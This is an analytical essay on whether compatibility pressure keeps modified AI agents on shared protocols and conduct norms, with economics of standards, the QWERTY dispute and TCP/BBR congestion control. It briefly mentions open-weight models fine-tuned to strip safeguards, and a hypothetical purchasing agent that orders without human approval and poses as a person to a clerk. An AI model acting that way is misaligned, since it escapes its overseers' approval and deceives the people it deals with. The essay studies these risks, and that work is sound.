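# Do network effects keep modified AI agents on shared protocols and norms?

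## What would it mean for a modified agent to leave shared protocols or norms?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, search the web and place orders. Much of that work involves other people's software, such as a database, a web shop or another company's agent. Programs that interact need common rules for their messages. People also want agents to follow common rules of conduct, such as asking a human before taking a risky step. But many people can now modify an existing agent, and no central authority checks whether the modified agent still follows either set of rules.

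Most of the world's offices came to use the same document formats, and to send email that every mail program can read, without being ordered to. A business that used incompatible formats would have had few people to write to, and that was usually reason enough to conform. The question is whether the same need for compatibility will keep modified agents on common protocols, and whether it will also keep them to common norms.

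### What people change when they change an agent

An agent is built around a model, a program that turns an input, such as a text, into an output. Today's models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples until the outputs improve. The model's behaviour comes from these weights, not from instructions that someone wrote. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, so hardly anyone does it. Most people who want their own model fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on new data. This changes its weights and so its behaviour, and it can be cheap. The report describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models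 on as few as 1,000 examples, taken from the outputs of stronger models.

A model alone only produces output. If it writes a request for 400 bearings from a supplier, other software has to turn that text into a properly formed order, send it and bring back the reply. This software is called the scaffold. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, lists the usual parts of a scaffold: a fixed text that goes in front of every call to the model (the system prompt), code that reads and carries out the model's tool requests, and code that extracts the final answer. A scaffold can also block an action, for instance by holding an order until a manager approves it.

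An agent is modified when someone other than its original developer changes its model, software or instructions. Someone who fine-tunes the model usually leaves the code that formats messages alone, while someone who rewrites the system prompt can alter the agent's conduct without changing the model's weights. Changes outside the model can matter for safety. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an evaluation on 750 tasks in physical or simulated surroundings in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

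Many of those who modify agents are firms adapting them to their own business. A hospital supplier might train a general model further on radiological images, and a retailer might give an agent it bought its own instructions and tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, 13 of which are business platforms where customers set up their own agents. The platform and the customer both shape the finished agent. As Staufer and colleagues point out, the platform cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model, so neither fully controls what the other contributes.

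Others start from open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and traced how people had fine-tuned, merged or adapted existing models to make new ones, often over several generations. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and that the original developers generally cannot monitor or recall these copies.

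Programmers also fork agent software, copying the code and developing it separately. Seven of the 30 agents in the Index have an openly published scaffold. But nearly all of the 30 ran on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so most of the differences among the most popular products at the end of 2025 lay in scaffolds and instructions. The Index selected for wide use and large developers, and was not designed to measure the many less widely used fine-tuned models.

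### Format, credentials and conduct

A protocol is a published set of rules for the form and order of messages between programs. The two most relevant here are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. A norm is a rule of conduct that others expect an agent to follow, whether or not any protocol can check it. Both become more important when agents delegate, and delegation is now part of what people mean by "agent". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "delegating tasks to other agents" in its definition, along with creating files and taking actions on the web.

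An agent departs most visibly from a shared protocol when it changes the message format, which covers field names, the order of steps and the protocol version. Software can check all of these automatically. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that every request must state the protocol version, and that a server treats a request without one as version 0.3. If the server supports only version 1.0, it returns an error. Two agents can also use the same format but interpret a message differently. Computer scientists call agreement on formats and protocols syntactic interoperability. Semantic interoperability also requires both sides to interpret the data in the same way. For example, an order for "400" can pass every format check and go unquestioned until delivery, even though the buyer meant 400 pieces and the seller read it as 400 boxes of ten.

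Shared rules also cover identity and security, including the keys, access tokens and signatures that accompany messages. An agent that accepts tasks over A2A publishes a card, a small file with its identity, abilities, address and login method. The publisher can add a digital signature, a code made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the card. Departures from these rules leave evidence, but a partner will find it only by checking.

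An agent can depart from a norm without leaving any trace in its messages. Ghumare writes that under A2A, an agent's partner sees its card, the task's number and the states the task passes through, but not its tools, memory, model or plan. Companies have good reason to want this, since it lets them work together without showing each other their systems. It also means that a supplier cannot see whether a buyer's agent has stopped consulting its owner before sending orders.

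### A purchasing agent and its suppliers

Suppose a pump manufacturer downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on ten years of its own orders, contracts and correspondence, and builds a scaffold around it. The resulting purchasing agent requests quotes from 300 suppliers, negotiates with them and places orders. Most of the suppliers have their own agents, while some have a website or a sales clerk. The purchasing agent could depart from what is customary in one of five ways. Compatibility pressure is the loss an agent suffers when it departs from what its partners can understand or will accept. It works only if the supplier notices the departure and then refuses to deal.

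Suppose the agent starts sending its orders in a new message format, with field names the firm invented. The suppliers' software detects the problem at once. Under MCP, a malformed request returns a protocol error, so the supplier gets no usable order and no one there has to decide whether to accept it. A supplier could write extra software to read the new format, but has very little reason to do so for a format that only one pump maker uses. Suppliers have more reason to support a protocol version that many buyers use. Ghumare's guide, for example, shows a sample card that offers each connection method in both the current and the previous version of A2A, so that callers using either version can connect.

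A missing signature is less certain to have consequences. Suppliers' agents need the purchasing agent's card to send it quotes and delivery notices. Suppose that one day the card is unsigned. AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes signing and verifying cards as separate options, each of which a developer has to switch on. A supplier that verifies cards will get an error and can stop there, while the others will carry on as before. If 30 of the 300 verify, the firm loses at most a tenth of its partners. Even a valid signature proves rather little. Ghumare (2026) notes in part 2 of *A2A v1.0* that it shows the card is intact, but the supplier must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. The signature carries no information about how the firm trained its model.

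Next, the firm removes the step at which a manager approves large orders. The supplier can't tell an unapproved order from an approved one. The MCP specification recommends approval but doesn't require it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" with the power to deny a tool call. In such documents, SHOULD marks a recommendation and MUST marks a requirement, and the same page uses MUST for the version details in every request. A2A does let the supplier's agent pause a task and ask for authorisation. But if a bare "approved" is enough to continue, the purchasing agent can send that itself, so the supplier would need to ask for a credential that only the manager holds. The supplier might not want to, because it benefits from large orders and the pump maker bears most of the risk of an order nobody there meant to place, at least until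 there is a dispute over the invoice.

The agent might also hide that it is an AI. This wouldn't arise with a supplier's agent on A2A, since that channel is for agents, but it could when the agent emails a small supplier's sales clerk under a human name. The clerk may or may not suspect something, and may not mind as long as the bills are paid. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default for 21 of the 30 agents in the Index, and business platforms generally left that duty to their customers. The lack of documentation doesn't prove that these agents conceal what they are, but it suggests that an agent that didn't disclose would not be unusual.

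Finally, some suppliers publish prices only on a website where they ask automated programs to stay away. They usually do this with robots.txt, a text file that lists what such programs should leave alone but doesn't block them. To enforce the request, the site has to distinguish the agent from a human customer, which depends largely on how the agent presents itself. In the Index, 7 of 30 agents published stable identifiers that a site could check. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, and 6 agents presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.

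Even a site that notices may find it hard to refuse. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent when it shopped for users. Amazon later obtained a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order, to keep Comet out, but a US federal appeals court lifted it on August 4, 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the judges held Amazon was unlikely to succeed under two computer-access laws, because it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers when giving the agent a task. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left that ruling in place in September. The decision concerns those two laws and a temporary order, and does not oblige a shop to serve every agent.

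### The hopeful argument, and two doubts

The optimistic argument is that agents that drift too far from shared protocols lose their partners, which limits the drift. The purchasing agent is valuable to the pump maker only because suppliers will deal with it. It would lose some suppliers with each step away from what they can read or will accept, and nearly all of them after many steps. The firm would notice that quotes had stopped and orders were failing, and would repair the agent or restore an earlier version. Other firms would see this and build on the common protocols from the start.

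The argument that network effects will keep modified agents on shared protocols has several strengths. It assumes only an interest in getting orders filled, not goodwill from the agent or foresight from its owner. It needs no central authority, which is an advantage for open-weight models because their developers cannot supervise the copies. It also fits the reason most firms modify agents, which is to improve purchasing, and a private message format does not help with that. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) makes a related argument that open protocols such as MCP can keep AI markets interoperable and decentralised, and head off monopolies. Supporters who extend the network-effects argument to conduct hold that if enough suppliers insisted on signatures, disclosure and proof of human approval, an agent that dropped these safety conventions would lose trade just as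 surely as one that garbled its orders.

But compatibility may preserve the message format and little else. The purchasing agent could send correctly formatted messages for years while spending without approval and posing as a person. An agent could also move to an entirely new protocol and still consult its manager before every large order. Whether agents keep using the same protocol is therefore a separate question from whether they keep following the same rules, and evidence that they do one may not be evidence that they do the other.

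The pressure to keep a shared format may also weaken, because it depends on incompatibility being hard to overcome, and language models are good at translating between formats. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that agents could reduce lock-in to the point of "killing" traditional network effects, the rise in a standard's value to each user as more others use it. The paper presents this as a benefit, because it would free customers from platforms that are hard to leave. The pump maker would then need only a little translation to use a private order format, where it once would have lost 300 suppliers.

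## How do network effects hold users to a standard?

The pump maker will stay on the common order format as long as being able to exchange orders with its 300 suppliers is worth more to it than having its own format. Economists developed most of the theory of such choices in the 1980s, with telephones, computers and typewriters in mind, and it applies almost unchanged to message formats.

### Merit and partners

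*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) begins with the telephone, which is worth more to each household the more other households have one. It also describes indirect effects. A buyer of a personal computer cares how many others buy the same hardware, because popular machines get more software. Foreign car makers sold less at first because buyers knew that fewer garages had experience with their cars. Agent protocols have both kinds of effect, since a firm that adopts a popular one finds more partners and more ready-made tools.

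Compatibility determines which users belong to the same network. If two telephone companies connect their lines, their customers form a single network. Otherwise, each company's customers can call only one another, however many telephones there are in the country.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer is willing to pay r + v(y) for a product. The first term, r, is what the product would be worth to its only user. The second is the value of the network, where y is the size that buyers expect it to reach, because they have to choose before they know. A simpler version will do here:

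value of a standard = m + b × n

Here m is the standard's own merit, n is the number of partners a user can reach with it, and b is the value each partner adds. Katz and Shapiro assume that each additional partner adds slightly less than the one before. In the simpler version, every partner adds the same amount, which makes the arithmetic easier but understates the value of a small network.

Suppose a firm has 100 partners, all on standard A, and each adds 0.1 units to A's value to the firm, for a total of 10. A new standard, B, is better designed, which makes it worth 3 units more than A before counting partners.

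### Why a better standard can fail to spread

A firm that moves to B alone gains 3 and loses 10. If all its partners moved too, it would have 13 instead of 10. With n partners already on B, the firm gets 3 + 0.1 × n there and 0.1 × (100 − n) on A. The two are equal when n is 35. This is B's critical mass, and the firm does better on B only when more than 35 of its partners are there.

If all firms are in a similar position, each one that moves past this point gives the rest another reason to follow. The market tips, meaning that a lead grows by itself until nearly everyone uses the same standard. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of this research, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) explain why even an equal split between two equally good standards usually won't last. As soon as chance gives one a few more users, everyone who is free to choose picks the larger one. They also mention exceptions,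 such as marketplaces where buyers dislike having too many other buyers around.

A switching cost is what a user pays to move from one standard to another, such as the price of rewriting software and retraining staff, not counting any loss of partners. If moving costs 2 units, B's critical mass rises from 35 to 45. Firms already on B would also have to pay 2 units to go back, so they will do so only if fewer than 25 of their partners are on B. Between 25 and 45, no firm has a reason to move. Switching costs therefore protect an established standard against a newcomer, and they can also keep a market split between two standards.

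Expectations matter as much as the number of users. Firms will all stay on A if they expect each other to stay, and all move if they expect each other to move, so either expectation turns out to be correct. Katz and Shapiro's model allows only outcomes in which buyers' expectations come true, but it still has several such outcomes when products are incompatible. In some of them, one seller has the whole market simply because buyers expected it to. When all the products are compatible, the model has just one outcome.

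Economists call it excess inertia when users stay with an old standard although they would all be better off moving together. In the example, nobody moves even though everyone would have 11 units after the switching cost, compared with 10 now. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, trace the problem to the time a change takes. If users have to move gradually, the early ones lose the most from incompatibility. The first firm to move to B drops from 10 units to 3, before counting the switching cost, and must then wait for others to join. The last firm gives up almost nothing by leaving A, because hardly anyone else is still there. Each firm therefore does better to move late, and if enough firms wait, the change never starts.

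Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite failure, excess momentum, in which a move to a new standard can strand users who stay with the old one. If 60 of a firm's 100 partners leave for B, the value of its partners on A falls from 10 to 4, although the firm has changed nothing. The partners who left had no reason to consider that loss when they decided. The network effects that kept the firm on A now push it towards B, even if A suited it better.

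This gives early users considerable influence, if they can count on others to follow. Farrell and Klemperer report that the same two economists showed in 1985 that, for given preferences, each user does better by choosing earlier. They call this the New Hampshire Theorem, after the state whose early primary gives its voters more influence over who runs for US president.

### How chance can pick the winner

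Early choices can also be accidental. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and no driver cares which side of the road to use. Drivers use both sides at first, but once somewhat more of them happen to keep to one side, the rest follow, and soon everyone drives there. Nobody could have predicted which side it would be, and something as small as a dog running into the road on the first morning might have decided it.

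Arthur then supposes that half the users prefer technology A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each chooses once, based on their own preference and how many earlier users each technology has. Suppose a user's favourite is worth 3 units more to them than the other technology, and each earlier user adds 0.1 to a technology's value. As long as neither technology leads by more than 30 users, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead rises or falls by one at random with each new user. Once A is 31 users ahead, its larger network outweighs the 3 units, and from then on even users who prefer B choose A.

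*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix that restates the model, treats it as a random walk between two barriers. At one barrier the market has settled on A, and at the other it has settled on B. The walk eventually reaches one of them, which takes 961 users on average with the numbers above. Both technologies start with an even chance, but an early lead of only 10 users raises A's chance to about two in three.

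Arthur concludes in the later, published version of the model, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), that the winning technology is not necessarily the efficient choice and that ordinary taxes and subsidies won't easily dislodge it. The model assumes that users can't change their minds, and the 1983 version also assumes that nobody owns or promotes either technology. Real owners do try to influence the outcome. Farrell and Saloner find that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently, and that announcing a product before it is ready can decide whether a new standard catches on.

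### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

The best-known example of a bad standard that survived is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how Christopher Latham Sholes built a typewriter whose metal arms jammed when a typist hit their keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. Remington took over production in 1873 and finished the layout. Sales were poor, and by 1880 the United States had hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters.

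At that stage another layout could still have won. In the 1880s several makers sold typewriters without the arms that had made QWERTY useful. Some had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. But late in that decade people learned to touch-type, using all their fingers and without looking, on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices bought machines that available typists could use, and new typists learned the layout they would find in offices. Between 1895 and 1905 the main rival makers began offering QWERTY too. They adapted to the typists because, as David points out, they could change their keys cheaply, while a trained typist could not easily relearn.

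David thinks the industry settled too early on "the wrong system". His evidence is the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. David writes that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists who retrained on it were so much faster that the training paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed the typing experiments, the ergonomic studies and the history of rival keyboards. They found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak, and concluded that it is about as good as any alternative. In three ergonomic studies they cite, Dvorak typists were 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. With a 5% gain, a typist who loses a month's work to retraining needs 20 months to make it up, so staying with QWERTY looks sensible.

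The Navy figure helps David less than it seems to. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, it is hard to see why so few employers tried it. David answers that a firm has little incentive to teach a skill that the typist can take to another employer. That might explain why firms refuse to pay for a year of training, but most typists surely stayed longer than ten days. The cost of switching was therefore too small to explain why nearly everyone stayed with QWERTY, unless Dvorak's advantage was slight, in which case they lost little by staying.

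Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular article on the same side, separates two claims that people often confuse. Nobody disputes that the past influences the future, but the claim that it holds people to choices that no longer make sense needs actual cases to support it. Such cases have been hard to find in the laboratory too. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites experiments that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan published in 2009, in which participants never stayed with an inferior product. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. However, laboratory markets are a fairly gentle test, because participants haven't spent years learning to use a product, as typists have with a keyboard.

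Defenders of the theory have a better reply than the Navy experiments. Farrell and Klemperer leave open whether Dvorak is the better keyboard. They argue that in 1888 there was clearly some chance that a better design would appear later, and that it might have been worth keeping the choice open. But no one then had both the means and a reason to pay typists to wait, which would have taken something like a patent on future keyboards. They add that waiting may not have been worthwhile, but the market gave no good test of that. This claim is more modest than David's and harder to refute, because it concerns options that nobody kept open rather than a known better product that everybody ignored.

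The critics have the better case on QWERTY itself. Galbraith and Kay (2025) count the keyboard's supposed inefficiency among the misconceptions that David's article helped to spread, in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*. Lewin (2001) notes in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* that critics have attacked both David's case and the whole approach that economists built around it. David had been more careful, and wrote that the story did not establish how much of the world works this way.

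But both sides agree that typists and manufacturers ended up on one keyboard. The theory predicts that users will converge on a standard, whether or not it is a good one. Nor does the standard have to be safe. If nearly every agent connects to its tools through MCP, a firm stays with MCP because of the number of tools it can reach. That number would be the same if the specification required a human to approve risky actions instead of only recommending it, as it does now.

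### Groups that leave together

The arithmetic so far has treated all partners as equally likely to move, but real firms often do most of their business within a small group. The firm that gets 10 units of value from its partners might get 8 of them from a cluster, a group of companies that mostly deal with one another. The pump maker, for example, might belong to a cluster with its foundry, its bearing supplier and the haulier that serves all three.

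If the firm switches from standard A to B by itself, it loses all 10 units, far more than the 3 it gains from B's advantage. If the whole cluster switches together, the firm keeps the 8 units from inside the cluster and loses only the 2 from outside, so it and every other member end up 1 unit better off. A switching cost of more than 1 unit per member would still keep them all on A. The partners outside also lose their links to the cluster if it switches, but its members have no reason to take that into account.

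Somebody has to organise such a move. Farrell and Klemperer expect large groups that can coordinate internally to lead changes of standard, and to get the best deals for doing so. They also cite Holmes, who attributed the migration of the US cotton textile industry to firms that cared least about being near the others and so could go first. Among companies that use agents, a dominant buyer could lead a change by telling its suppliers which format it will accept from next year. A software firm that runs the agents of a whole trade could also do so, since it can update them all overnight.

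### Firms that support both

A firm doesn't always have to choose. It can add B and keep A, which economists call multi-homing. Suppose that supporting both standards costs 1 unit. The lone firm then keeps all 10 units from its partners, gains 3 from B and pays 1, so it is 2 units better off without having persuaded anyone to join it. Leaving out switching costs, the three cases compare as follows:

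| Who adopts B | Partner value lost | Cost of supporting both | Result with a gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, dropping A | 10 | 0 | 7 worse |
| The whole cluster, dropping A | 2 each | 0 | 1 better each |
| One firm, keeping A as well | 0 | 1 | 2 better |

The last row assumes that B is useful even to a firm that is its only user, perhaps because it suits the firm's internal records. If B helps only in messages to partners who also use it, a lone firm gains nothing and ends up 1 unit worse off. A cluster that does four-fifths of its business among its own members would gain 2.4 of the 3 units and still end up 1.4 units better off.

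A firm that supports both A and B has only partly left A, since it still uses A with every partner that expects it. If most of its partners come to support both, the firm can drop A and save the cost of maintaining it, and A may disappear quite quickly. But as long as everyone can still be reached through A, firms that have not adopted B lose nothing by ignoring it. A can then survive for decades because everyone keeps it as a precaution.

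*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) groups multi-homing with converters, which translate between two standards, as one path. The other three are negotiating in a standards body, following a leader, and leaving each user to decide. Katz and Shapiro note that a common standard needs the consent of every firm that is to adopt it, while one firm can build a converter, or adapter, by itself. Honeywell did this in the 1960s so that its computers could run programs written for IBM's.

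Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even where it would benefit society as a whole, because it lets smaller rivals offer access to the same partners. Firms with small networks tend to favour it. How hard it is to support both standards therefore depends partly on the network owner's business decisions. An owner can make it harder by changing its interface often or by using contracts that forbid customers to use a rival. Farrell and Klemperer single out such contracts as especially threatening in markets with network effects.

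### Where the pressure is strong

In this model, a firm or group adopts the new standard when its gain exceeds either the cost of supporting both standards or the combined cost of switching and losing the partners it would leave behind. Compatibility pressure is therefore strong only where both costs are high compared with what anyone stands to gain.

A group that leaves a standard loses many partners when links run densely across the whole population. Imagine 1,000 firms that each trade evenly with all the others. If 100 of them leave together, each keeps only about a tenth of its partners and loses about 9 of its 10 units. If each firm gains 3 units by leaving, roughly 700 would have to leave at once to make it worthwhile. Email is a little like this, since almost anyone may need to write to almost anyone else. Industrial purchasing is usually more clustered, so a group of manufacturers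 and suppliers could change its order format without much regard for the rest of the economy.

How difficult dual support is depends heavily on the technology. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, uses railway track gauge to illustrate network effects, because a gauge is more valuable to a railway the more of its neighbours use it. The entry treats gauge as a technique that railways choose rather than a product they buy. A line that serves two gauges needs extra rails or different wagons. An agent may need only a second set of message templates and somebody to maintain them. An A2A card that lists two versions of the protocol is an example of this kind of dual support.

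An established standard also has a weaker hold on users in a fast-growing market. Farrell and Klemperer note that rapid growth makes existing users less important relative to new ones, so the first to switch wait less time for partners. The number of firms now using agents may therefore be a poor guide to how firmly a protocol will hold its users once many more firms have agents.

Users may stay with a standard even when departing from it costs little. If a different order format would gain the pump maker only half a unit, the firm won't pay even a dual-support cost of 1 and will use the common format alone.

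## Which rules can compatibility pressure enforce?

A firm that fears losing partners has a reason to follow the rules those partners need it to follow, but it needs another reason to follow the rest.

### Conventions and cooperative norms

The philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) defines a convention as, roughly, a regular way of acting that each person wants to follow as long as the others do, where some other way would have worked too. The drivers on Arthur's island have a convention once they all keep to the same side of the road. They don't need police to enforce it, because a driver who switches sides is likely to be among the first to get hurt.

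Compatibility pressure can enforce a shared message format. Suppose two agents each choose between two formats, and each earns 2 units if their choices match and nothing if they don't. If both use the first format, an agent that switches alone loses its 2 units, whether or not anyone is watching.

Other rules require people to give something up for the sake of others. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), distinguished norms that help people coordinate from norms that answer a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by breaking the rule whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all break it than if all keep it. Cooperative norms are of this second kind. Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that people follow such norms if they expect enough others to do so and believe that others think they should, and might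 punish them otherwise.

Suppose eleven agents use the same online services, and a safety rule requires each of them to limit its requests so that the services don't fail. An agent that obeys is worse off by 1 unit because it loses time, and the ten others are better off by 3 units in total, or 0.3 each.

| Other agents that obey | Earnings if the agent obeys | Earnings if it breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
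| 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |

In every row, an agent gets 1 unit more by breaking the rule. A lone breaker gets 3, while the ten others drop from 2 to 1.7 each. If all eleven agents break the rule for this reason, each gets 0 instead of 2. A breaker also stays fully connected, because its messages are still in the right format.

Partners could change this by refusing to deal with an agent that breaks the rule. If each agent in a pair also earns 2 units from exchanging messages, a single refusal would make the rule-breaker lose twice what it saved. But the partner first has to notice the breach. The partner also loses 2 units by refusing and gains only 0.3 units if the other agent obeys, so each partner would rather let someone else refuse.

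For the pump maker's agent, the order format is a convention, and avoiding web pages whose owners don't want automated visitors is a cooperative norm. Having a manager approve large orders fits neither description well, because it mostly protects the pump maker itself. The company will keep that step out of self-interest as long as it thinks mistakes cost more than delays.

### How a TCP sender slows down

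The internet provides a long-running test of a cooperative norm inside a very successful protocol. The protocol, TCP (Transmission Control Protocol), splits data into numbered packets. The receiving computer acknowledges the packets that arrive so that the sender can resend the rest. Packets from many senders pass through the same routers. A router stores packets in a buffer when they arrive faster than the next line can carry them, and drops them when the buffer is full.

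Congestion control is the sender's response to these losses. The sender limits how many packets it has in transit at once, and this limit is called its window. *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* (Floyd and Fall, 1999) describes the rule that standard TCP software had followed since 1988. The window grows by at most one packet per round trip while all packets arrive, and shrinks by at least half after a loss. After a loss, a sender with a window of 20 packets therefore drops to 10 or fewer and needs at least ten round trips to recover. Engineers introduced the rule after a series of "congestion collapses" in 1986, when computers retransmitted so many packets unnecessarily that the network was busy but did little useful work.

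A sender that ignores packet loss can still communicate with everyone, because its packets have the correct format and the receiver acknowledges them as usual. The receiver may well get its file sooner, but this harms strangers whose packets cross the same line.

Floyd and Fall simulated this with three TCP connections and one sender using UDP, a simpler protocol that has no congestion control of its own. The faster the UDP sender transmitted, the more the TCP connections backed off, until the UDP sender was using nearly all of the line's capacity. In another simulation, the UDP packets also had to cross a second line with 9% of the first one's capacity. Most of them never made it across, so sending faster didn't benefit the UDP sender, but it still crowded out the TCP traffic on the first line.

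Floyd and Fall concluded that users had "no concrete incentives" to use congestion control and sometimes did better without it. Other users couldn't supply the incentive, because they don't know who shares their line, so Floyd and Fall wanted routers to supply it. A TCP sender's speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its loss rate, so its speed should halve when the loss rate quadruples. A router could look for heavy senders whose speed had hardly changed after such a rise in losses and restrict them until they slowed down.

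Congestion control is partly a convention. *Contracts* (2025) explains that senders can't tell how many others they are competing with, so they can find a fair share only if they all interpret signals such as the loss rate in the same way. Several interpretations would work if everyone shared them. But a sender that knows its fair share can still take more.

*On incremental deployability* (2018) models two selfish TCP sessions sharing a line as players in a prisoner's dilemma. If they play only once, both switch off congestion control. If they play repeatedly, cooperation can survive as long as each cooperates only while the other does. This kind of conditional cooperation is a poor description of the internet if Floyd and Fall are right that senders can't identify each other.

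*Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) models a network in which every sender adjusts its own congestion control to get as much data through as possible. With older TCP software, the network remained reasonably efficient because greedy senders lost so much data that they gained little from being greedy. Newer versions recovered from losses better, and with them selfish behavior made the network very inefficient. *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems* (Christin, Grossklags and Chuang, 2004) explains that this result implies selfish users of the newer software would turn congestion control off. Yet the newer software was spreading across the internet, and the network had not collapsed.

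### Google's departure from the rule

The best-documented departure came from Google, which in 2016 introduced BBR, a congestion control algorithm that estimates how much the line can carry instead of waiting for packets to go missing. It is designed for high speed with short queues, and Google did not present it as a way to take other people's bandwidth. Only the sending server has to change, so Google could adopt it without asking anyone, and every browser could still load its pages.

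Most connections that compete with BBR use CUBIC, the default in Linux and the most common congestion-control algorithm on the internet, which slows down after losses much as older TCP does. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (*BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*, 2025) had the two compete for a line on a test network. The first version of BBR took more than its fair share when the router's buffer was small and less when it was large. A single BBR connection also tends to take a fixed portion of the line, however many CUBIC connections it competes with. The second version, from 2019, responds to losses and generally got less than its fair share.

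Google's third version, from 2023, is harder to characterise. In the Wi-Fi tests of *TCP BBR Performance over Wi-Fi 6* (2025), it and CUBIC alternated, one surging while the other collapsed. Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues tested it on a network whose routers mark packets to signal congestion before dropping any. One BBR connection competing with five CUBIC connections took more than 99% of the bandwidth, when an equal share would have been about 17%. That result is extreme and comes from one particular setting. When Philip and colleagues (2024) tested live services, YouTube was among those that took the least bandwidth from competing services, despite using BBR. The worst was Mega, a file-sharing service, which left competing services with 63% of their fair share on average. How much a service sends clearly matters, as well as which algorithm it uses.

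BBR spread quickly at first. A 2019 survey by Mishra, Sun and colleagues estimated that it carried more than 40% of internet traffic, and predicted that some version would replace CUBIC as the leading algorithm. But *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2024) checked 20,000 popular websites again in 2023 and found that BBR's share of sites, measured from Ohio, had fallen from 18% to 15.5%. CUBIC had between 35% and 44%, depending on the region. Only about half of the sites were in both surveys, so the small decline may not mean much, but BBR had stopped gaining. CUBIC was still dominant in 2026, according to *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026), while Google used the third version of BBR for its search site and YouTube.

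Mishra and Rastogi's team had suggested a reason in earlier work. BBR gains at the expense of CUBIC, so its advantage shrinks as more senders adopt it, and past a certain point the remaining CUBIC users do better. A message format becomes more attractive as it spreads, but an algorithm that benefits from other senders' restraint becomes less attractive. This declining advantage can keep a norm from disappearing, though those who still follow it are worse off than before.

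Nobody cut Google off for any of this. Brown and colleagues (2024) are less concerned about how unfair BBR is than about "the lack of resistance" to deploying algorithms that don't share fairly with TCP. The internet avoided another collapse, but the narrower norm of taking no more bandwidth than a standard TCP sender would has weakened considerably, and compatibility did nothing to protect it.

### Why congestion control mostly held

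Christin and colleagues suggest that most users had too little to gain. In their model, a sender's share of the line depends on how fast it expands its window compared with the other senders. If 100 senders equally share a line that carries 100 megabits per second, each gets 1 megabit per second. A sender that doubles its rate of expansion gets 1.98. The gain is less than 1% of the line's capacity, and the user would have to modify the computer's networking software to get it.

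This is less convincing than it looks, because the user's own connection has become almost twice as fast, which many people would want while waiting for a large download. The gain is small only if their connection was already fast enough.

Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023) argue in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* that this is now usually the case. Most transfers finish before congestion control has much effect. Video accounts for most of the data, and each stream needs limited bandwidth. Even live game streaming uses at most 20 to 30 megabits per second. Internet providers also limit each customer to the speed they paid for and keep customers' traffic apart, so a customer whose software takes more than its share mostly harms their own household.

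Their evidence is suggestive but thin. Of nearly 10,000 speed tests from June 2023, 4,133 had enough data to analyse. The team excluded tests in which the application or the receiving computer was the bottleneck, and those that probably ran over mobile networks, which left 35. They acknowledge that they can't tell from such records what a more aggressive sender would have gained. If they are right, the providers deserve part of the credit, because their equipment now does some of what Floyd and Fall wanted routers to do.

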